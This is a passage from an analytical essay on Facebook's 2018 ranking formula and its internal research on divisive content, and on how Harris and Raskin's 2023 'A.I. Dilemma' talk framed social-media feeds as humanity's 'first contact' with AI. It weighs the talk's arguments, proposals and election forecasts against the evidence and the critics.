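| Reply accepting an event invitation | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The formula did not distinguish quarrels from other conversations, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a stranger's like earned 0.3. The surveys had also found that many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum.

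Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society told Metz that Facebook's surveys looked quite limited, because the documents did not mention asking people about the content of posts and comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had run three tests before the launch, and that MSI was not a "sea change" because earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares.

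Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, though time on the platform declined. Metz cites a later internal note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both can be true, since people also spend time on other parts of Facebook. Either way, Facebook's reply to the film was incomplete. The company had given up some viewing time to get more comments and daily users, so it had replaced one proxy objective with another.

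### What Facebook's researchers found

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race, while the company's posts about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost some of it, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously.

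One of them checked that November whether posts with more negative comments got more clicks. They did for BuzzFeed and across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and a provocative story might attract both clicks and abuse under any ranking. But the researcher worried about what publishers would learn from it. In the memo, which Metz quotes, the researcher compared the feed to fast food and concluded that the incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission". This was a description of something very like misalignment, in nearly the same word, more than four years before Harris and Raskin's talk.

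In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they had found that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the platform.

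These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians who run negative campaigns may want to blame an algorithm. Spanish politics was also bitter because of the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. Even so, parties in several countries described the same change in their own behaviour, and some of them disliked it. Their accounts are consistent with a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, described by Nieman Lab (2019). About fourteen months after the algorithm change, NewsWhip found that articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had risen and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that such articles might have risen regardless of the algorithm. A platform's usual test, which changes the algorithm for a random group of users, could not easily settle the question, because parties and publishers write the same posts for users inside and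 outside that group.

Researchers also examined what the formula spread, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. People did find posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of favouring comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

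### Which fixes Facebook adopted

The most important dispute was over a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". When deciding whether to show someone a post, the system estimated how many comments and shares the post would collect as it spread from that person to their friends and onwards. It boosted posts that were likely to start long chains of resharing. In early tests on posts about politics and health, weakening the boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

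Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to testing it but told her, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The change was meant to correct a flaw in MSI, but Zuckerberg would accept it only if it did not materially lower MSI.

Facebook announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

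A second dispute concerned the angry emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a *Washington Post* article, traced how its value changed:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts, low-quality political news and health misinformation. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts that attracted disproportionate anger. By July employees were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because managers had not wanted to treat one emotion differently from another. Some staff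 had also argued that anger could be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Another employee suggested removing the angry button, which Facebook did not do.

When the company finally set the value to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Users were as active on Facebook as before.

The *Post*'s headline gave some readers the mistaken idea that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objected that Facebook had given all five new emojis the same value. According to a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite, users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so love added about 25 times as many points as anger. The problem was that the angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts. Techdirt is probably wrong, though,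 to describe the 2018 cut as applying only to anger, because Metz reports that all the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019.

Several other corrections came only after something had gone wrong. Facebook had given live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage it, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. The company capped the weight at 60 immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a bad post by halving its score, which still left a post with a score of a billion at the top of the feed.

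### What Haugen inferred

Haugen joined Facebook after the 2018 change, so her account of that decision relies on documents and colleagues. In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and people's safety, and "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits".

Stepanov's memo supports her on the largest fix, but "consistently" is too strong. Facebook did weaken the downstream boost for politics and health, and according to Hagey and Horwitz it was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before Stepanov's meeting. Profit also does not explain the delay over the angry emoji well. Removing it did not reduce activity, and the reason staff recorded at the time was reluctance to rank emotions. Facebook may have feared a loss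 that never happened, but the published memos do not establish that.

Haugen also told the senators that engagement-based ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in places like Ethiopia, as MIT Technology Review (2021) reported, and that Facebook had not rolled out its safety systems in most of the world's languages. The ranking research covers what spread on Facebook, what users said about their feeds and what parties said about their tactics. It can make it plausible that ranking contributed to violence, but measuring that contribution would require evidence from outside the platform.

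Facebook defended itself by denying a broader claim than its researchers' findings supported. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal*, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Nick Clegg, then its vice president of policy, wrote in a memo to employees that the evidence did not support the idea that social media was the "primary cause of polarization" (quoted in Fortune, 2021). But a ranking change can make political posts nastier without being the main source of a country's divisions.

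The political scientists Petersen and Bor (2021) disputed the idea that platforms turn otherwise peaceful people into trolls, arguing that some people are simply hostile. Their view is compatible with much of the internal research, because a formula that rewards long comments and reshares can give hostile people a larger audience without making anyone more hostile.

In her eight complaints to the SEC, which Just Security summarized, Haugen's lawyers went further than her testimony by alleging that Zuckerberg misled investors in 2018 when he announced that Facebook would emphasize meaningful interactions over engagement. According to Gizmodo Australia, an internal Facebook document states that the new approach made misinformation and hate speech worse. Facebook's internal memos show that the company wanted more comments and reshares from the start, but they do not establish whether Zuckerberg's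 announcement broke securities law.

She mainly proposed opening Facebook's data to independent researchers and, as Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* reported, banning engagement-based ranking. The article criticized her for placing too much faith in technical solutions, and cited the legal scholar Daphne Keller's argument that regulating the algorithms would probably also raise free-speech problems. A ban would also have hurt Facebook. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) included an employee's presentation from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?", which reported that use of Facebook dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off.

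That presentation answered its title question with "Probably", but raised a subtler worry. It argued that good ranking hides posts from friends who don't interest you, so adding another friend has no immediate downside. People then collect acquaintances, become less willing to share anything personal with them, and give bad content more ways to spread. If that is right, ranking may have helped cause the decline in personal posts that the 2018 change was supposed to reverse. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and Facebook's data scientists never settled why the numbers had fallen.

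### Why the documents mattered to the later claim

Before 2021, people who described feeds as misaligned AI had to argue from theory, from recommendations collected outside the companies, or from the memories of former staff. From 2021, they could cite a company that had chosen a proxy objective, learned from its own researchers that the proxy was doing harm, and kept much of it for years. Politicians also treated the subject as one about AI. John Thune, who had chaired Harris's hearing in 2019, told Haugen that "we should encourage" technology employees like her to speak up, according to CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021). He wanted Americans to be fully aware of how platforms were using "artificial intelligence, and opaque algorithms" to keep them hooked.

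The documents only partly support Harris and Raskin's statement that "no one intended those things to happen." Nobody at Facebook seems to have designed the 2018 formula to make Polish politics nastier, but by April 2019 researchers had told colleagues that parties were blaming the formula for doing so. After that, the company had reason to expect the harm when it made choices about the formula. Better knowledge of how the formula worked would not have been enough to prevent the harm, because the people who had that knowledge could not change the formula's objective, and the person who could change it wanted to protect the engagement it produced.

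The documents also count against the idea that humanity had lost control of its first AI. Employees had decided that an angry reaction was worth five points, and they could change that number. According to Metz's account of the formula, they chose it over a few weeks in late 2017. In July 2020, when employees were deciding whether an angry reaction should be worth half a point or nothing, they asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

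## Early 2023: the argument of the A.I. Dilemma briefings

Harris says he took up the issue of generative AI because people inside the AI laboratories asked him to. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, friends who had gone to work at the laboratories called him and Raskin to warn that a large jump in capability was coming. They meant GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had not yet released. In March 2026, Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification that the callers thought competition between the companies was out of control and wanted him to "go wake up all the institutions in Washington".

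He first asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years were not already handling this. He later told the author Sam Harris, in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, that their policy papers had not led to action. He had not taken their worries very seriously himself. More than ten years later, he recalled being frustrated at an effective altruism conference in about 2015 that people were preoccupied with a future AI when he thought a runaway AI already existed "and it's called social media".

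These accounts all come from Harris, who does not name the callers, and the details vary. He told Sam Harris that he and Raskin had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI", whereas in the talk they mention dozens of phone calls. But the callers were right about GPT-4, which OpenAI released five days after the recorded talk.

Harris and Raskin turned the interviews into slides and presented them in New York, Washington and San Francisco to national security officials, journalists and other senior contacts. They gave the recorded version at a private gathering in San Francisco, where Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. The Center for Humane Technology put the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), online on 5 April and used its description to encourage viewers to ask their political representatives for hearings on AI risk.

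### The argument in seven steps

Harris and Raskin start with what they call three rules of technology, then apply them to social media and to generative AI. The steps are scattered through an hour of examples, but in order they are:

1. A new technology creates new responsibilities, which the law does not yet cover.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.
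4. Social media feeds started such a race, for attention, and it ended badly.
5. Society did not fix the problem because it had come to depend on the platforms.
6. Generative AI has started another race, but society does not yet depend on it.
7. Society should therefore slow the public release of generative AI now.

Raskin illustrates the first step with privacy. He says Americans did not need a legal right to privacy until manufacturers mass-produced cameras, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one more or less from scratch. Raskin thinks lawmakers are still working out what the attention economy takes from people and how to protect it.

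The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. Harris told the television journalist Lester Holt that ChatGPT's launch was "like firing the starting gun", according to a transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other companies concluded that they would lose to Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's technology into its products, unless they also released something.

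An invented example shows why a company might join a race it would rather avoid. Two companies, A and B, can each release a new model now or test it for a year. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| A releases now | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing now. If B tests, A earns 5 instead of 3, and if B releases, A earns 2 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both release and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Suppose each early release also does $4 billion of damage to the public. The companies ignore that cost because other people bear it.

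Harris and Raskin describe this situation when they say that no single company can stop the race. However, it depends on the numbers, and the third step is too strong as a general rule. Manufacturers race to make cheaper solar panels without any agreement to slow down, and buyers benefit. A race ends badly when the winning move harms the racers or somebody else, so each new technology needs its own evidence of such harm.

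The talk offers little evidence that feeds caused the harms Harris lists. He presents them as though his audience already accepts the link. The sources under the video cover brain scans, voice scams, chatbots and many other topics, but include no study of social media's effects on people. The speakers offered somewhat better evidence in print. On 24 March they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the *New York Times*. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) links to two *Wall Street Journal* reports on Facebook's internal research and to a poll about the 2020 election. The poll found that 61% of Republicans still doubted Joe Biden had won fairly, but it did not measure how much feeds contributed to that doubt.

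### Entanglement

Steps five and six explain the urgency. Harris says that an 18-year-old without a Snapchat or Instagram account is socially excluded, that journalists have to promote themselves on Twitter, and that elections and national security now run through the same platforms. He calls this entanglement, meaning that so much depends on a technology that it becomes hard to regulate. He and Raskin ask their audience to imagine going back to the moment before this happened with social media, and say that generative AI is at that moment now.

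Harris and Raskin also present evidence that the time to act was passing quickly. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and Microsoft had just added its chatbot to the Windows 11 taskbar. This is consistent with step six, because many people can use a product before anyone depends on it. But they don't explain how to tell when use has become dependence, so a government could not know whether it still had time.

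Facebook's internal documents suggest that the company left its feed's known faults alone for so long because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept a fix that materially lowered engagement, not because society depended on Facebook. Raskin himself later gave a similar example in a public conversation with Harari in October 2024, which the Center for Humane Technology published as *Yuval Noah Harari*. He said that Facebook could have sharply reduced misinformation and hate speech by removing the reshare button after a post had passed through two people, but did not because engagement would have fallen a little.

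Dependence on a platform makes some remedies harder. A government would find it difficult to close Instagram if small businesses sell through it. But Facebook could remove a button without society giving up the platform, so dependence is a poor explanation for why it didn't. If companies leave faults in place because the faults are profitable, acting early on a technology helps only if someone also changes what is profitable.

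### What Harris and Raskin proposed

Their main proposal is to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They say this does not mean stopping research or refusing to build AI. Companies would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug and aircraft makers do, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous.

They also pass on two suggestions from others. One is to make developers check who their customers are before giving them access to a model, a rule that banks call "know your customer". The other is to make developers pay for damage their models do, including leaked models, much as a parent pays when a child breaks something in a shop.

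Liability could stop the race in the invented example without any agreement between the companies. If a company must pay an amount *L* for releasing early, it earns 5 − *L* from doing so when its rival tests, and 2 − *L* when its rival releases. Testing earns 3 and 0 in those cases. Testing is therefore better whatever the rival does if

$$L > 2.$$

Since each early release does 4 billion dollars of damage, courts would have to make companies pay for more than half of it. They might manage that for fraud, where a victim has a known loss, but political damage would be much harder. Near the end of the talk, Raskin warns that sceptics will demand to see the harm, and says that with social media it was always difficult to show that a specific post had caused a specific harm. The warning is fair, but the same difficulty is a serious problem for the liability rule he has just recommended.

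The comparison with drugs has a similar problem. A drug trial can show what a medicine does to the people who take it, but the worst effects Harris and Raskin attribute to feeds are on elections and public debate. In the 2024 conversation, Harari said of the companies' safety tests, "how can you test history in a laboratory?" He thought the tests could establish safety only in a narrow sense. If he is right, a company could pass every test before release and still cause the kind of harm the speakers blame on social media, or a regulator could demand proof that no company can supply. A gradual release would make more sense, because people could watch for effects and reverse course, but it might not satisfy anyone who wants proof of safety first.

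The speakers' own example of a leak poses another difficulty. Facebook had recently offered a language model to researchers who filled in a form, and within days someone had put it on the internet. Customer checks and better security might have prevented this, but slower public release would not have, because Facebook had not released the model to the public.

Harris also signed an open letter in March 2023. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that the letter demanded a six-month halt to AI development, whereas in the talk he and Raskin say that research can continue. Both demands gain time, but holding back a finished model protects the public from its misuse, while halting development also stops companies from building something they cannot control. Harari, who signed the letter too, said in 2024 that nobody had really expected everyone to stop.

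The speakers anticipate the objection that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Harris replies that the United States would instead lose by releasing AI carelessly, because a country whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts cannot govern itself well. He adds that the Chinese government was keeping chatbots from its public because it could not control what they said, and Raskin says that Chinese developers learn a great deal from models that American companies release openly. These are reasonable points about public release in early 2023, but they would not do much to support halting research, and the point about Chinese caution would hold only while China remained cautious.

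Harris and Raskin look to the Cold War for a model of this coordination. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and ABC broadcast a panel discussion afterward. Harris says that the film, which Soviet television showed in 1987, helped create a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean. Raskin suggests a similar national discussion among the heads of AI laboratories, safety experts and civic leaders.

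The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a newsletter article from April 2023, objects that this gets the history backwards. Before the film appeared, Americans had already passed nuclear-freeze resolutions in hundreds of places, and a million people had rallied in New York in June 1982. The panel also included Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and other members of the national-security establishment. Harris was still citing the film in 2026, offering as evidence that Ronald Reagan was depressed for weeks after seeing it and that the White House later sent its director an appreciative note. The film may have affected Reagan, but the earlier protests make it hard to credit it with creating the public demand for arms control. Harris and Raskin say much less about how such a movement might form around AI.

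### What carries over from feeds to generative AI

The talk is weakest where it connects the two contacts. Harris blames the first on AI that was maximizing engagement, but he says the AI in the second is "not even optimizing for anything particularly" and that the danger lies in the capabilities companies are putting into society.

| | First contact | Second contact |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Selects existing posts | Produces text, images, sound and code |
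| What the companies compete for | Attention | Market dominance, and an intimate place in users' lives |
| Harms that Harris lists | Information overload, addiction, doomscrolling, sexualization of children, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news, breakdown of democracy | Automated hacking and cyberweapons, blackmail, revenge porn, scams, fake religions, tailored extremist messages, "reality collapse" |

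Taken literally, Harris's remark is wrong, because developers do optimize language models for something. Raskin explains earlier in the talk that the models learn by predicting missing words, and Harris describes how developers then train them with human feedback, which he compares to training a dog with a clicker. Harris probably means that a language model has no built-in goal comparable to keeping a person on TikTok, which was a fair description of a model that simply answers questions.

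Another difference is that most of the harms in the second list require somebody to misuse a model, whereas a feed can do most of the damage in the first list while an ordinary person uses it as the company intended. The speakers' examples include a scammer who copies a child's voice from three seconds of audio and a program that finds and exploits a flaw in an email server. Harris also imagines the Chinese government giving every American TikTok user a filter that makes them sound like Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and says this would have nothing to do with how TikTok ranks its videos.

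Raskin worries most that developers do not know what a model can do when they release it. He and Harris call the new systems golems, after the clay figures of Jewish folklore that come to life. As developers made models larger, he says, the models suddenly became able to do arithmetic and answer questions in Persian, which nobody had trained them to do. He also cites a test of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what another person is thinking. By that measure, models went from the level of a four-year-old in 2020 to nearly that of a nine-year-old in November 2022, and researchers noticed only in February 2023. Another of his examples is a claim that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry.

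Raskin expects such surprises to come faster. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that AI would need four years to score 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it took less than one. He adds that models were beginning to generate their own training data and speed up computer code. He says that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", whereas AI makes stronger AI. He allows that progress might level off.

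If this is the danger, feeds are a limited guide to it. A bad proxy objective can explain why a feed promotes posts that its users dislike, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, but not why a criminal can use a chatbot to write malicious code. The remedies also differ. Facebook could reduce some harm by changing the weight on an angry reaction, but a model that is useful to both programmers and hackers has no equivalent number to change. Customer checks might help with hackers but would have done nothing about the harm from Facebook's feed.

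More of the argument about institutions carries over. In both cases companies compete to attract users, release products before anyone understands their social effects, and leave other people to bear much of the harm. This can be true even if a feed and a chatbot are not two versions of the same AI problem. A closer match would require companies to reward chatbots for holding people's attention. Harris and Raskin predict something like this when they say that a "race to intimacy" will follow the race for attention. But that prediction is about what companies will choose to optimize, and it fits badly with the statement that the second contact is optimizing for nothing in particular.

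### Did AI fail, or did business and law?

Even the account of first contact is open to a different objection, because feeds mostly did what their owners wanted. If the public suffered, one could say that profitable companies had legally harmed everyone else. Machine learning would then be like the chemical process in a polluting factory, and the main questions would be about ownership, advertising and regulation.

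In a short blog post, *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan called it "rather impressive" that the speakers could discuss a race dynamic without discussing the political economy of the technology sector. He still saw a lot of value in the talk, particularly its points about intimacy. The Connector was harsher, arguing that Harris and Raskin focus on the power of tools and give too little attention to the power of corporations and the state. It suggests a cynic might add that this focus puts technologists like them at the centre of any solution.

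Carrigan's complaint is partly unfair. Harris and Raskin do say that companies are racing for profit and market dominance, and that only a few laboratories can afford the computers. The Center for Humane Technology blames broken business models in its summary of the talk. But Harris also says that companies are in the race "not because they want to be, but because they're caught", which makes them sound like victims of the situation.

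As long as both invented companies would earn more by testing than by racing, they have a reason to negotiate, and an agreement would help everyone. If each instead earned 4 when both released early and still earned 3 when both tested, they would have nothing to negotiate, because both would prefer the outcome that harms the public. Only an outside authority could change that outcome. Raskin allows for both possibilities in his reshare example when he says that Facebook may have feared losing to TikTok, "or maybe they just wanted a higher stock price." An agreement with TikTok would have addressed only the first motive.

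CHT generally answers this kind of criticism by saying that its subject has always been incentives. Raskin and Harris both like to quote the investor Charlie Munger, who said that if you show him the incentive, he will show you the outcome. In the 2024 conversation, Raskin described the harms of social media as "foreseeable outcomes from a business model". Harris told Sam Harris in 2026 that it was a myth that such harms were unintended consequences nobody could have predicted, and that people who looked at the incentives could have seen roughly where they led.

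This is hard to reconcile with the tone of the 2023 talk, in which the engineers' goal seemed innocuous and YouTube's staff did not know that better recommendations would lead people into "micro cults". The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can foresee a harm without wanting it, but they lead to different advice. If the engineers could not have known, the lesson is to go slowly and study each model before release. But more time and study would achieve little if anyone could have predicted the result from the business model, since the same companies would release the same kind of product a year later for the same reasons. The second account fits the later years better, judging by the evidence from Facebook, where managers kept parts of a formula after researchers had told them of the damage. It supports liability and other rules that change what companies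 earn, which the speakers mention only briefly, over delay, which is their main proposal.

### What "first contact" suggests

In science fiction, first contact is humans' first meeting with beings from another world. Applied to social media, the phrase suggests that AI is an agent with its own purposes, that it came from outside human society, and that humanity faced it as one side in a contest it could win or lose. Harris and Raskin encourage the comparison by speaking of "this little alien that's suddenly talking to people" and of an alien intelligence in the Windows taskbar. But when they introduce the golems, they also say they do not mean that the systems have minds or goals.

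Harari has been less cautious. He and Harris had known each other for some years and, according to ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, an earlier joint interview, met on an expedition to Antarctica at the invitation of the Chilean government. In the talk, Raskin credits him with the idea that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Laws, religions, nations and friendships depend on language, so a non-human system that tells persuasive stories can interfere with all of them. Harari compared this with the arrival of religion, which he described as the last time non-humans had created a persuasive myth.

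In the *New York Times* essay, Harari and colleagues take this further, calling language "the operating system of human culture" and saying that people have "summoned an alien intelligence". They repeat that humanity lost its first contact with AI, here called "primitive A.I.", and ask readers to master AI "before it masters us". Fortune (2023) quoted a more practical line, that competition for the market "should not set the speed" of deployment. Harari used the operating-system image again that year in an article for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari Argues that AI Has Hacked the Operating System* (Harari, 2023). The phrase "first contact" appears in the talk two weeks before the essay, and Raskin later described it as CHT's own.

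In 2024 Harari explained why he thought of feeds as agents. He counts a machine as AI if it can make decisions, invent ideas and change by itself. In his account, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube told their algorithms to increase engagement, and the algorithms experimented on millions of people, discovered that outrage worked, and "decided" to spread it. He compared this to automating a news editor's job. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of industrial technology and an F for social media.

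This is partly accurate, since ranking models find patterns that nobody programmed into them. But "decided" leaves out the people who set the ranking criteria, such as the Facebook employees who chose how much weight to give each reaction.

The idea of a defeat has the same drawback. If humanity lost, the obvious candidates for the winner are the companies and their shareholders, who are human. Many other people also gained something. When the moderator asked about them, Harari said he was grateful to have met his husband online 22 years earlier, but that the damage to public conversation was so great that the grade was still an F.

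His policy proposals are practical and don't require anyone to regard AI as an alien. He told the same audience that a company should be liable when its algorithm promotes a hateful conspiracy theory, because the decision to promote it is the company's own. He also wanted a ban on AI systems that pretend to be human. The alien metaphor probably helps an audience take seriously a system that does things its makers did not plan, but it makes it harder to see who should be legally liable.

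### The "last human election"

Raskin made the boldest forecast in the talk, that "2024 will be the last human election." People would remain as figureheads, he said, but "whoever has the greater compute power will win". AI would write campaign messages, test versions of them across the whole population, and run bots that spend years befriending voters to persuade them. He acknowledged that campaigns had been testing messages on voters since about 2012, but said AI would also write them. The *New York Times* essay two weeks later was more cautious, predicting that the 2028 presidential race "might no longer be run by humans."

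CHT itself was more measured by December 2023. In the podcast episode *How Will AI Affect the 2024 Elections?*, Harris, Barcay and Raskin said AI would increase existing risks to elections.

AI played a part in the 2024 election. The New Republic reported that thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them that voting in the Democratic primary would prevent them from voting in November. Trump posted AI-generated images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. Voters had expected worse. *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (Sanders, 2024) reports that in a Pew poll, nearly eight times as many Americans expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the election as expected it to be used mostly for good.

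Sanders was writing at the end of a year in which 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote, and his title gives his conclusion. TIME ran a similar verdict as its headline, *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*. CNAS's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) had argued the same in September, though before the American vote. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, worried more about public alarm than about the technology. In Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections*, he says that there were very few deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) and that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem". He expects AI to help good and bad actors pursue the goals they already had, a much less dramatic change than the one Raskin described.

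These assessments count against people who expected deepfakes to overwhelm the 2024 elections. They are weaker evidence against Raskin's forecast, because he said 2024 would still be an ordinary election, the last of the old kind. Counting deepfakes would also miss the method he emphasized, in which bots build private relationships with voters over about six years. The first American presidential election that could prove him right is in 2028.

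That leaves the forecast unrefuted but without much support. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the campaign with more computing power won because of that power rather than its candidate, its money or the state of the economy. Raskin did not say how to separate these causes. He also told the audience that 2023 was "the year that all content-based verification breaks", meaning that a voice or a face would no longer prove who somebody was. The Connector accepted the warning about cloned voices and said security managers should act on it, but objected to the word "all".

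## March to December 2023: how journalists, legislators and executives received the claim

Harris and Raskin showed their slides to invited audiences for several weeks before the public could hear the talk. One early audience, at the Paley Center for Media in New York, included more than a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business. The technology journalist Steven Levy attended and titled his *Wired* column about it *How to Start an AI Panic*. The recorded talk took place in San Francisco on 9 March. In podcast notes published on 24 March, the Center for Humane Technology also mentioned a presentation in Washington but did not give its date.

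The Daily Beast, in its article accusing social media critics of pivoting to AI, wrongly puts the New York event a month after the open letter that called for a six-month halt to AI development. The letter drew public attention only in the last week of March, after Harris and Raskin had spoken in all three cities. The same article dates Levy's column to March and reproduces a post of his from 2 March, so the New York event was probably the first of the three, at the very start of the month.

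The order matters because people in those audiences could have signed the letter after hearing the talk. Steve Wozniak, who introduced the speakers in San Francisco, did sign it (Axios, 2023). But he already thought well enough of them to introduce them, so his signature is poor evidence that the talk changed his mind.

The audience at the San Francisco talk heard the comparison with social media about seven minutes in. There is much less evidence about whether they repeated it afterwards or acted on it. The Center for Humane Technology, which organized the talk, describes the audience as leading technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of large language models. The recording leaves out the question session, which might have shown what they thought.

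### How journalists responded

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) particularly wanted to reach journalists, whose coverage it thought was missing the stakes. In CHT's transcript of the talk, Raskin opens with a story about explaining image generators to reporters in January 2022. They nodded, said "cool", and asked which database the pictures came from. He compares their minds to a rubber band that stretches around a new idea and then snaps back, and warns the audience that the same will happen to them when they go home.

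The reporters had partly missed the point, since an image generator makes a new picture instead of looking one up. But it learns to do this from enormous collections of existing pictures, so their question was less foolish than it sounds. The rubber band comparison also gives the speakers an easy explanation for any listener's second thoughts. A listener might become less worried because the idea is hard to hold on to, or because the evidence looks weaker the next morning.

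Levy's doubts were about how Harris and Raskin presented the danger. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes his view that people need to be thoughtful about releasing AI, but that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". His reaction to the talk is understandable. Harris and Raskin tell the audience they are not there to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which an artificial general intelligence smarter than humans runs out of control, but they also compare AI to nuclear weapons and ask people to imagine a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944. They say within the first few minutes that many AI researchers see a real chance of human extinction, and repeat this near the end.

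On 24 March, the same day as the podcast, the *New York Times* published the essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin. It brought the first-contact claim to general readers, but most of the reactions that The Daily Beast collected were about the essay's tone or about extinction. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* called the piece "bananas". Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who writes about the risks of AI, called its comparison of AI to an aeroplane that its engineers think might crash "wildly misleading". Anne Applebaum, also of *The Atlantic*, and the television presenter Mehdi Hasan shared the essay without criticism. This helped spread the claim, but they may not have been endorsing it, since the essay made several arguments.

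Weiss-Blatt is unusual in responding to the first-contact sentence itself. She found it funny because Harari and Harris were using Twitter to spread fear, with about 540,000 and 193,000 followers respectively. This is a weak objection. Harris says in the talk that journalism can't exist outside Twitter, so he would expect even a critic of the platforms to need an account. Her complaint about *The Social Dilemma* is better. Harris had said in the film that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they did not intend to have. Weiss-Blatt, crediting the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, replies that Harris offered no evidence that designers can do this on purpose.

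The Daily Beast's own main charge is that critics such as Harris, Frances Haugen and the investor Roger McNamee were losing attention to AI safety researchers and hastily changed their message to compete. Harris's 2019 testimony to the US Senate counts against this in his case, because it included most of the first-contact argument before ChatGPT became popular.

The article is stronger on Harris's use of evidence. It recalls a presentation at Google in which he treated "email apnea" as though doctors agreed on it, and claimed that reading one email makes the liver release glucose and cholesterol. It also points out that excessive caution and delay can hurt people, citing opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified crops. But neither those cases nor Harris's comparison with nuclear weapons helps much in judging how dangerous a language model is.

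### "Half of AI researchers"

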